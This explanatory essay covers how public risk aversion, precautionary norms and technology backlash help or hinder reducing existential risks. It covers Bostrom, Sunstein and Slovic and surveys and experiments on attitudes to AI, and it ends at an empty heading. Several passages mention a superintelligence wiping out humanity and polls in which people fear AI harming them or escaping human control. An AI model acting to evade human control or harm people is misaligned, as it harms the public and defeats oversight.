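# Public risk aversion and cultural precaution as constraints on existential-risk reduction

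## Existential risk and the kinds of public caution

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential for a good future. The examples researchers discuss most include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and private donors can lower such risks, but nearly everything they could do costs money, restricts somebody or requires a new law, so much depends on what the public will accept. Many people are wary of new technology, which can lead them to support limits on a dangerous technology, but also to reject one that would have protected them. Sometimes their wariness has little to do with danger, and they object instead to the noise, the cost or the owner.

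Disputes about technology often conflate several attitudes. Public risk aversion is a population's tendency to prefer a safer option to a riskier one with an equal or higher expected payoff. Cultural precaution consists of norms and institutions that hold back a new technology until someone shows it to be safe. A technology backlash is organised or widespread opposition to a particular technology, whatever its motive. A preference for stasis is a wish to keep things as they are, regardless of how dangerous a change would be. One person can have all of these attitudes, but they lead to different demands, only some of which would lower existential risk if met.

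### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorts risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person and how probable they are. An existential risk affects all of humanity, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan also falls outside it, though it might destroy the cities it hit.

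The second half of the definition covers disasters that leave people alive. Goff's *Scale and Existential Risk* summarises Bostrom's list as revised in 2013, which has three categories besides extinction. In permanent stagnation, civilisation lasts a long time but never gets beyond a level of technology far below what is possible. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably bad form. In subsequent ruination, it reaches a good form and then loses it for ever. Goff notes that what counts as "flawed" is a matter of judgement. Including stagnation creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to slow technology down, because a lasting standstill could itself be an existential disaster.

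A risk can count as existential even if it later turns out that nothing could have gone wrong. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people must make decisions using the best estimate they have at the time. Relying on such estimates makes arguments with the public harder to settle, since most existential risks have no record of past frequencies.

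### Restraining dangerous technologies and building protective ones

Two broad ways to lower existential risk from technology are to restrain the technologies that create it and to build protective technologies, such as a broad-spectrum vaccine, whose main effect on existential risk is to lower it. Bostrom's policy of "differential technological development" combines the two. It slows dangerous technologies and speeds up beneficial ones, and tries to have protective technologies in place before the dangerous ones spread.

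Restraining a dangerous technology requires laws in nearly every country that could build it. How complete the coverage must be depends on the technology. Bostrom thinks imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could end humanity if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the open environment. He also doubts that anyone can permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least where it needs no rare materials or big factories. Restraint therefore requires the public to give up products it might have enjoyed, accept inspection and monitoring, and support pressure on states that refuse to join. The public has to do this before any visible disaster, because the first one may be the existential catastrophe itself.

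Protective technology first needs money. Markets will tend to supply too little of it, because a lower risk of extinction benefits everybody, including people who paid nothing towards it. Bostrom's list of things to fund includes vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors, protective gear, the mapping of near-Earth asteroids and rehearsals of emergency quarantine. Many of these also need more personal consent, because somebody has to volunteer for the trial, take the vaccine or live near the laboratory. Bostrom also lists surveillance, since it helps governments to enforce rules, but plenty of people who would happily pay for asteroid tracking would object to surveillance.

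Reducing existential risk requires both restraint on dangerous technologies and development of protective ones, partly because defences can fall behind new threats. Around the turn of the century, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Some technologies could also be both dangerous and protective. In 2002 Bostrom described how a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, could wipe out humanity, but in the same paper he recommended developing superintelligence early because it could reduce other risks. A public that is cautious about new things in general will make restraint easier and protection harder, and the net effect depends on which matters more in the case at hand.

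### Risk aversion

Economists define risk aversion with a utility function, u(x), which measures how much a person values an amount x of some good, such as money or lives saved. The function is concave (u″(x) < 0) when each additional unit adds less value than the last. A person with concave utility prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, E[x], because u(E[x]) > E[u(x)].

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, retell a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Programme A will save 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. On average both save 200, yet 72 percent of respondents chose A. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the number saved. Then A has a utility of √200, or about 14.1, while B has an expected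 utility of a third of √600, or about 8.2. This person would not switch to B until its chance of saving everyone reached about 58 percent. They would even choose to save only 67 people for certain over the original gamble.

Risk aversion in this sense is a willingness to give up some expected benefit for safety, and the curvature of u determines how much. It doesn't include a preference for inaction, so if leaving things alone is the bigger gamble, the risk-averse choice is to act. Bostrom and Ord make this point about technologies that might raise human intelligence. They argue that a risk-averse person has to count both the new dangers such a technology creates and the existing ones, like pandemics, that smarter people might be better at preventing.

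In the same experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described identical programmes to another group in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 percent took the gamble. No single concave function of the number of survivors can produce both majorities. Losses seem to weigh more heavily than equal gains, and people will gamble to avoid them, so how cautious a population looks depends partly on whether the question describes lives saved or lives lost.

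### What people perceive as risky

The formula also takes the probabilities and outcomes as given. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what people mean when they call something risky. They asked a group of experts and several lay groups, including one from the League of Women Voters, to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. They also found technical estimates of deaths per year for 25 of these. The experts' ratings followed the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing, while the lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, and the experts ranked it twentieth.

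The lay respondents thought that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the gap. They feared a disastrous year. In later work Slovic had people rate hazards on many qualities and found that the ratings fell into two main clusters. One, which he called "dread", combined a lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Dread in particular was associated with a desire for strict regulation.

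Annual deaths are a useless measure of an existential catastrophe, which has never happened. People who dread rare disasters are at least worried about the right kind of event. Unfamiliarity is a worse guide, because a new vaccine is as unfamiliar as a new pathogen. Bostrom doubts that the fear response is a reliable guide at all. Human attitudes to risk grew out of long experience with wild animals, epidemics, car accidents and wars, all of which left survivors who could adjust, but nobody has witnessed an existential disaster. People may dread a nuclear reactor and overlook something far more dangerous that has no history or pictures.

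### Precaution and trial and error

Risk aversion is an attitude to gambles, while precaution is a rule for what to do when nobody has yet shown whether something is harmful. The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. The weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this sensible. Under the weak form, a government may limit low-level exposure to a suspected carcinogen without waiting for incontrovertible proof, but it must still weigh the costs.

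The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) states it as "Until safety is established, be cautious; do not require unambiguous evidence." A 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, put the burden on whoever proposes the activity. In the strictest versions of the principle, the activity should not proceed until they have met that burden.

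Sunstein objects that regulation has dangers too. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator who holds back a drug leaves some patients without treatment. Microbes released to clean up an oil spill might spread and do damage, but the oil will certainly do damage if it is left. If every option carries some risk of harm, a rule against risking harm forbids them all, including the precautions it requires. Sunstein argues that people who find the strong principle helpful are usually attending to only one part of the system. Slovic's results suggest that they focus on new and dreaded risks and neglect familiar ones.

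The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a deeper objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he attacked "trial without error", the demand that people know how an experiment will turn out before they may run it. He argued, roughly, that nobody can tell in advance which new things will prove harmful. Small trials reveal errors before they do much damage, and successful trials produce knowledge and wealth that help a society cope with surprises of every kind. In his view, people therefore discover how to be safe by trying things, and a rule that makes trials harder to run also leaves in place every hazard that a successful trial would have reduced. He and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had earlier argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it elsewhere, onto people with less practice in dealing with it.

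This argument is strong for most technologies, and the history of medicine and aviation offers many examples. But it holds only if somebody survives the error and can learn from it. Bostrom writes that with existential risks "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Extinction would leave nobody to learn, and the survivors of other existential catastrophes would have no chance to use what they learned.

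The reply rules out trial and error for existential catastrophes, but many dangerous technologies fail in small ways first, and people can learn from those failures. A laboratory leak that infects three people is the kind of error Wildavsky considered useful. The reply also does not apply to trials whose worst outcome is limited. A vaccine trial with a few thousand volunteers can go badly wrong without threatening humanity, while the release of a self-spreading organism may have no such limit. The reply therefore supports an exception to trial and error for technologies whose first serious failure could be an existential catastrophe, but not a general rule that new things must wait.

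Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, has tried to define that exception, arguing for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, even at a low probability. Politicians delay when the costs of a precaution fall now and the benefits fall in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all. For irreversible harms, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, adds that regulators who lack information should pay to keep an "option" open, so that they can still prevent the harm later. Paying now for the means to halt a technology would be one example.

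The hardest cases are those in which people can list the possible outcomes but not say how likely they are, which Sunstein (2024) examines in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If the range of outcomes has limits, ordinary arithmetic may still settle the matter. A rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having wherever in that range the true benefit lies. If the range has no limits, regulators may turn to maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, the second option looks wiser. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits the rule to cases where reliable probabilities are missing, the chooser cares little about gains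 beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option includes an outcome one can hardly accept. The threat must also be realistic.

Advanced AI meets these conditions only in part. Many people think it could bring very large benefits, and someone who cares about those benefits does not meet the condition about gains. Sunstein warns that maximin goes wrong where removing the worst case would also remove possible "miracles", impose high costs or create uncertain risks of its own. Bostrom rejects maximin because no available choice brings the risk of extinction to zero. Every option therefore has the same worst outcome, and maximin recommends whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were coming anyway. He proposes instead to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, which he calls Maxipok and offers only as a rule of thumb. Maxipok requires at least rough probability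 estimates, and it can favour building something new.

### The preference for stasis

Some people would refuse a change even if they thought it safe. Bostrom and Ord study the irrational form of this attitude, status quo bias, in which a person favours an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they cite, researchers offered California electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 percent chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

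It can be reasonable to prefer what one already has. In one experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 percent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which is not irrational. Similarly, a person who loves an old street may reasonably want it left alone. But it is an error to judge that a change would have worse consequences for everybody only because it is a change.

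Their reversal test is a way of finding such cases. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as average human intelligence, we ask whether they think it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they believe the present level is a local optimum, a point from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a long scale are like that, so they should explain why this is one of them. They may have a good reason. Evolution may have already tuned the quantity, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of switching may outweigh the gain. Or the possible losses from a change may be much larger than the possible gains.

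A second version deals with those replies together. Imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe, permanent gene therapy would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will raise intelligence above its old level. If nobody should put the poison back, then a rise in intelligence seems to be good even with the transition costs and risks included, and it is hard to see why using the therapy would have been wrong had there been no poison.

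The same question applies to the pace of technology. We can ask someone who opposes faster progress in biotechnology whether slower progress would be better. If they say yes, they pass the test, because they think the present pace is too fast. They fail only if they want exactly today's pace and cannot say why. The test also does little to rebut fear of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord admit that its results are less definite for very large changes, and that keeping things as they are can be prudent when the potential losses are very high and the potential gains low.

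### Backlash and its motives

When people protest, sue, boycott or vote against a technology, the backlash alone does not show whether risk aversion, precaution, a preference for stasis or some other state of mind produced it. A backlash against AI could have many motives. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) reviews survey research in which Americans and Europeans report concern about privacy, job losses and the erosion of human oversight, often while granting that AI could help in medicine or transport. Of these concerns, only the erosion of human oversight is obviously connected to existential risk, and even a respondent who reports it may be thinking of an unfair loan decision.

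### Three people who say no

A man who opposes a data centre near his house because the cooling fans keep him awake is part of a backlash, but he need not be averse to risk or attached to the past. He would object just as much if the computers were designing vaccines, and a sound wall or a site in the next county would satisfy him. If the company moved there, it would run the same computers for the same purposes, and extinction risk would not change.

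Moving dangerous work to the next county does not help a woman who refuses a 1 percent risk of human extinction whatever the benefit. She doesn't mind a noisy building, but she wants the work to stop everywhere, which requires a treaty. Her refusal may reflect extreme risk aversion, though refusing whatever the benefit is a strong condition. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, present life a utility of u, and the best life the technology could bring a utility of U. The gamble raises her expected utility only if 0.99 × U is greater than u. If she thinks present life already has more than 99 percent of the value of the best attainable one, ordinary expected-utility reasoning explains why no benefit could persuade her. If she thinks there is much more to gain, she must be treating extinction as infinitely bad, giving extra weight to the worst outcome as some decision theories allow, or following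 a rule like maximin.

It matters more for policy whether she would accept the technology if it carried a 1 percent risk of extinction but removed a 3 percent risk from pandemics. If her concern is survival, she should accept it. If she still refuses, she objects to causing the risk rather than to facing it. Psychologists call it omission bias when someone prefers a harmful result of doing nothing to a less harmful result of doing something. A public concerned with survival will support protective technology as well as restraint, while one that objects to causing risk will support only restraint.

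The third person rejects a new vaccine platform, a method for making vaccines against many different diseases, because it is new. If five years of good trial results would change his mind, he holds a strong form of the precautionary principle, and governments can win him over by funding the trials early, before a pandemic makes the delay more harmful. His position still has a fault, which Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* illustrates with a paper mill that could replace chlorine with a new bleaching agent at no cost. A rule that presumes harm until long study is complete blocks the replacement, or at best yields no recommendation, while the mill keeps using chlorine. If no amount of evidence would change his mind, he has a preference for stasis, and better trials won't persuade him. He may come round once the platform has been in use long enough to seem ordinary.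 The same preference gives him no reason to want fewer nuclear weapons, since he is already used to them.

People who worry about new technology for different reasons might give a pollster the same answer, and the usual methods of analysis would not separate them. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, research on attitudes to AI relies almost entirely on relations between variables across a whole population, which cannot detect groups of people who combine the same worries in different ways. Average concern could rise because more people fear extinction or because more people live near a data centre, and a government would need to know which before acting on the number.

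## What surveys and experiments show about public caution

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast. That answer could come from someone worried about extinction or from a truck driver worried about his job. Polls that name the danger and experiments that make people choose between dangers are more useful for learning whether public caution tracks existential risk.

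### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too fast". The centre recruits its panel by random sampling, so these figures probably describe the country better than polls of people who volunteer to take surveys.

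Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about 8 in 10 respondents to the same poll also called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so their answers don't show which goals they would give up for the others. Support for "human control", like support for human oversight in earlier surveys, also may not reflect concern about catastrophe. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the robots in *The Terminator*.

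CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances. Someone who refuses any risk of extinction, whatever the benefit, would want to stop development. The majority in this poll seems instead to expect some benefit from AI and to want more time to make it safe.

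Questions about superintelligence come closer to existential risk. In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that would outdo people at almost any mental task, including science, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Those who opposed it were not necessarily all among those who doubted human control. Some may have objected to companies having so much power, and would have felt the same about a machine that obeyed its owners perfectly.

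In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News and asked directly about extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it would become too advanced for humans to control. It is hard to know how literally to take these answers, because one respondent may call a one-in-ten chance "somewhat likely" while another uses the phrase only for a chance above 50 percent. In the same survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

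The September 2026 polls also came at a frightening time. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Some of the worry in those polls may fade with the news. But Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which compares nationally representative surveys from five years between 2021 and 2026, also finds Americans increasingly worried about harm to themselves, to others in the country and to future people. In the latest survey, 69 percent supported a ban on creating sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences. This is a very cautious position, but it has little to do with extinction, because AI could be dangerous without being sentient.

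### Caution in other countries

British respondents endorse even stronger statements. In a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults, 89 percent agreed that companies should hold back AI products until they were proved safe, even if this slowed things down. That is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, which reports the poll, adds that almost three quarters would restrict or ban some uses on ethical or social grounds even if they brought economic benefit. People agree with statements like these partly because some tend to agree with whatever they read. The statement about safety also gives delay as the only drawback, so respondents did not have to weigh proof of safety against a specific benefit, such as getting a cancer test sooner.

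*UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 UK adults with focus groups, also found overwhelming support for more active regulation. One participant, a former teacher in Lancashire, complained about who benefits from AI: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, which accompanies Margetts and Mökander (2025), reports that 56 percent of British people who never used AI saw it as a risk to society in 2025, against 26 percent of weekly users. People learn almost nothing about the chance of extinction from using a chatbot every week, so a gap this large suggests that much of the caution is a response to something else. That could be unfamiliarity, which Slovic's studies linked to perceived risk, although the gap may also arise because wary people avoid AI.

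A question that doesn't mention AI is a better test of whether people connect AI with extinction. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. Climate change came first at 58 percent, followed by nuclear weapons at 42 percent and pandemics at 37 percent.

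In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are one researcher's guesses, but the public ranks the risks in almost the reverse order. The British survey is more than two years old, and AI would probably rank higher today. Still, far more people express a fear of AI destroying humanity when the question mentions it than when they have to think of it themselves.

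### Agreement and salience

People can tell a pollster that AI is advancing too fast without the issue having much salience, which is how much it affects what they think about, how they vote and what they do. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it isn't yet extremely important to them. The AP-NORC question about human control doesn't show how salient AI is, because respondents rated how important that goal should be within the government's approach to AI. Someone could rate it "extremely important" there and still care much more about paying the rent.

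Measuring the salience of AI requires comparing it with other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey that did this with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. When asked about particular effects, 60 percent were concerned about relationships and 57 percent about jobs.

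Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They found widespread pessimism about how AI and automation would affect jobs, and limited knowledge of either. They wanted to explain why this pessimism had not made AI a strongly polarising political issue. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* reports that the share of American adults who worried about AI "a fair amount" rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025, a small increase given the amount of news that year.

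AI has probably become more salient to voters since then, because by October 2026 data centres had become prominent in major races for the American midterm elections. But voters' concerns were often local. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, found that the public worried about data centres' effects on electricity prices, power outages and the water supply, and supported policies to regulate their development. Such polls provide very little information about what voters think of extinction.

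### Which dangers move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, wanted to know why so few people who worry about AI do anything about it. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to present each group of participants with a different AI harm, then measure both what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition. The randomised trial followed in March 2026, with 3,467 British participants. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan of analysis before they saw the data.

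Human extinction scored lowest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 14, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 38 for damage to relationships. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial included people who were prepared to act.

A major strength of the trial is that chance decided who read about which harm. In an ordinary poll, people who fear extinction may differ in many other ways from people who fear job losses. But the scores show only how the harms compare with each other. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act, or that reading about extinction had no effect. The ranking may also shift with the news. Anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over fake nude images from the chatbot Grok peaked.

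Trippenbach and colleagues had reached a similar result in the United States in October 2025 using a different method. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest on average, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

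Forced choices of this kind stop people from calling everything important, which was the weakness of the AP-NORC ratings. But they measure relative appeal, so a message can finish last and still persuade. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one line about a chatbot therapist, and a clumsy line could have hurt existential risk in the same way. Participants also didn't have to act on their choices. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

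Environmental harm worked best in the British experiment, but the American researchers did not test it. Jobs worked best in the American experiment and only moderately well in the British one. Extinction came last in both, even though the methods and countries differed, which is fairly good evidence that it was a weak motive at the time. Both experiments took place before the alarming news of September 2026.

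Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of the extinction message: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with anything they can't relate to their own lives. Their experiment compared messages without testing these explanations, which rest on earlier psychology. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an exception to the first explanation because it did move the public. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract to audiences in 1983, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many of whom remembered bombed cities firsthand. If they are right, remoteness weakens the extinction message more than its subject does, and a serious accident with AI could make the message much stronger.

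A weak message could still do harm if it distracted people from other dangers. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three preregistered experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with 10,800 American and British participants. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about bias, disinformation or job losses. They remained more worried about the immediate harms throughout. So people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two subjects, at least during a short experiment.

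People can also change their minds about the probability. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI rose by about six percentage points. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because respondents chose between seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to another. Of the 35 people whose answers changed, 29 raised their estimates, and newcomers' estimates changed most.

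The survey had no control group or later follow-up, and people who attend a talk with that title are unlikely to be typical. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard survey told people to assume that AI companies would face little interference. The results show that an hour of discussion can raise estimates among people who are already interested, but the survey did not measure whether any of them later wrote to a politician.

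### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Someone who thinks extinction is likely may still give it no special priority if they consider it only slightly worse than other disasters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people see extinction this way, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranks these in the same order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

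Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because extinction also removes every future generation. Fewer than a quarter of the British participants in the basic version agreed with him. The rest were comparing the number of deaths, and by that measure they were right, since the first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second.

Answers differed in other versions of the question. When the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, just under half of respondents found the complete loss uniquely bad. More than three quarters did when the question described a very good future that humanity would otherwise have had. People therefore seem able to value the long-term future, but they do not think of it when a question involves billions of deaths.

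These are hypothetical judgements about badness and do not show what anyone would pay. Matthew Coleman, Caviola and others came closer in a later series of studies, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), by asking Americans and Chinese people about priorities. Both groups wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the probability of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach about 30 percent before prevention became the highest priority. The studies were a follow-up and did not strictly replicate the earlier work, but their results fit it, because people who regard extinction as one very bad disaster among several will rank its prevention alongside other public goods.

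### Dividing a budget among fatal risks

Even a public that cared only about survival might spend its money badly. The disease programmes in *The Reversal Test* saved a number of people, and such numbers can be added together. Existential risks combine differently because humanity has to survive all of them, and surviving a pandemic does little good if an asteroid then kills everyone. The chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each.

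Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to spend a fixed budget in this situation. Suppose that humanity survives risk i with probability sᵢ if nobody spends anything on it, and that each unit of money adds aᵢ to that probability. If vᵢ is the amount spent on it, the chance of surviving everything is

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

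One more unit spent on risk i multiplies S by a factor that depends on aᵢ / (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ), or 1 / (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ). The money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest sᵢ/aᵢ. Spending raises sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ for that risk, and once this sum reaches the next-lowest ratio, the two risks should share the money so that their sums stay equal. A risk whose ratio is still above that level when the money runs out gets nothing.

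A risk deserves more money if it is cheap to reduce and, less obviously, if humanity is less likely to survive it. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4 and 40 percent. Raising the 4 to 9 is better than raising the 40 to 80, because humanity's chance of surviving both would be 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) rather than 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

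The researchers then asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants put more money into risks that were cheap to reduce, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers measured the spread with entropy, which would be 0 if all the money went to one risk and about 1.10 if each got a third. Participants' allocations averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations.

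They also fitted a formula to the participants' choices, in which the chance of survival and the cheapness of reducing a risk count separately instead of as a ratio. It can be used to estimate what a typical participant would do in a new case, such as this invented one:

| Risk | Survival chance with no spending | Gain from the whole $100 million | Ratio s/a | Best spending | Typical participant |
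|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | $75 million | $51.3 million |
| B | 30% | 30 points | 1 | $25 million | $35.3 million |
| C | 80% | 10 points | 8 | nothing | $13.4 million |
| All three | 4.8% | | | 15.0% | 13.4% |

The bottom row gives the chance of surviving all three risks. The typical participant takes money away from A and spends some of it on C, which humanity would probably survive anyway. An equal split would lower the chance of survival further, to 11.1 percent.

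To test whether difficulty with the arithmetic explained the results, the researchers ran a second experiment with new participants. They described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster, and told one group how many times larger each survival chance would become if the whole budget went toward improving it. Neither change helped, and 59 percent of the group given the extra figure failed a basic attention check. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each with its total risk of catastrophe, so they don't have to compare projects one at a time.

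The participants were members of the public working on abstract problems, and the researchers recommend repeating the study with policymakers. The experiment also left out the diminishing returns of real spending, which would favour a more even split. The neglect of survival chances may matter less in practice than in the laboratory. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, the difference changes their ratios by only a tenth. The best allocation then depends almost entirely on how much a given sum would reduce each risk, which participants took into account reasonably well. Their habit of giving every risk a share would remain a problem, because with chances like those a small budget should usually go to a single risk.

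### Perceived risk and support for military AI

Before collecting data for *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) predicted that people who see more danger in AI would want less of it in the military. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses, from analysing satellite images of supply routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated their agreement with four statements: that AI would cause widespread unemployment, take away people's control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters, and threaten humanity's existence if its development went unchecked.

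Contrary to the prediction, respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, even after the researchers controlled for other attitudes such as hawkishness. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people reason from strategic necessity, believing that if AI is powerful and dangerous, their own country had better have it. This would be a kind of caution, but it leads towards an arms race, which most people who worry about existential risk from AI want to avoid.

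There are other possible explanations. People who pay attention to AI may think it powerful in every respect, and so rate both its dangers and its military usefulness highly. Some respondents also choose high numbers on every scale, which would produce a positive link even if the two opinions were unrelated. Only one of the four risk statements was about existential danger, so the result may mostly reflect fears about jobs or elections. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these possibilities, but an experiment could do so by giving some respondents a reason to think AI more dangerous and then measuring whether their support for military uses rose.

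In all nine countries, though, the same respondents gave the least support to the system that kills without human intervention, and support generally fell as a use became more lethal or left less to human judgement. This matches the American majority's preference for human control, and it holds in countries with very different governments and enemies. But a person can hold this preference about how armies should use AI and still want their own army to have the most capable AI in the world.

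## How much safety ordinary risk aversion would pay for

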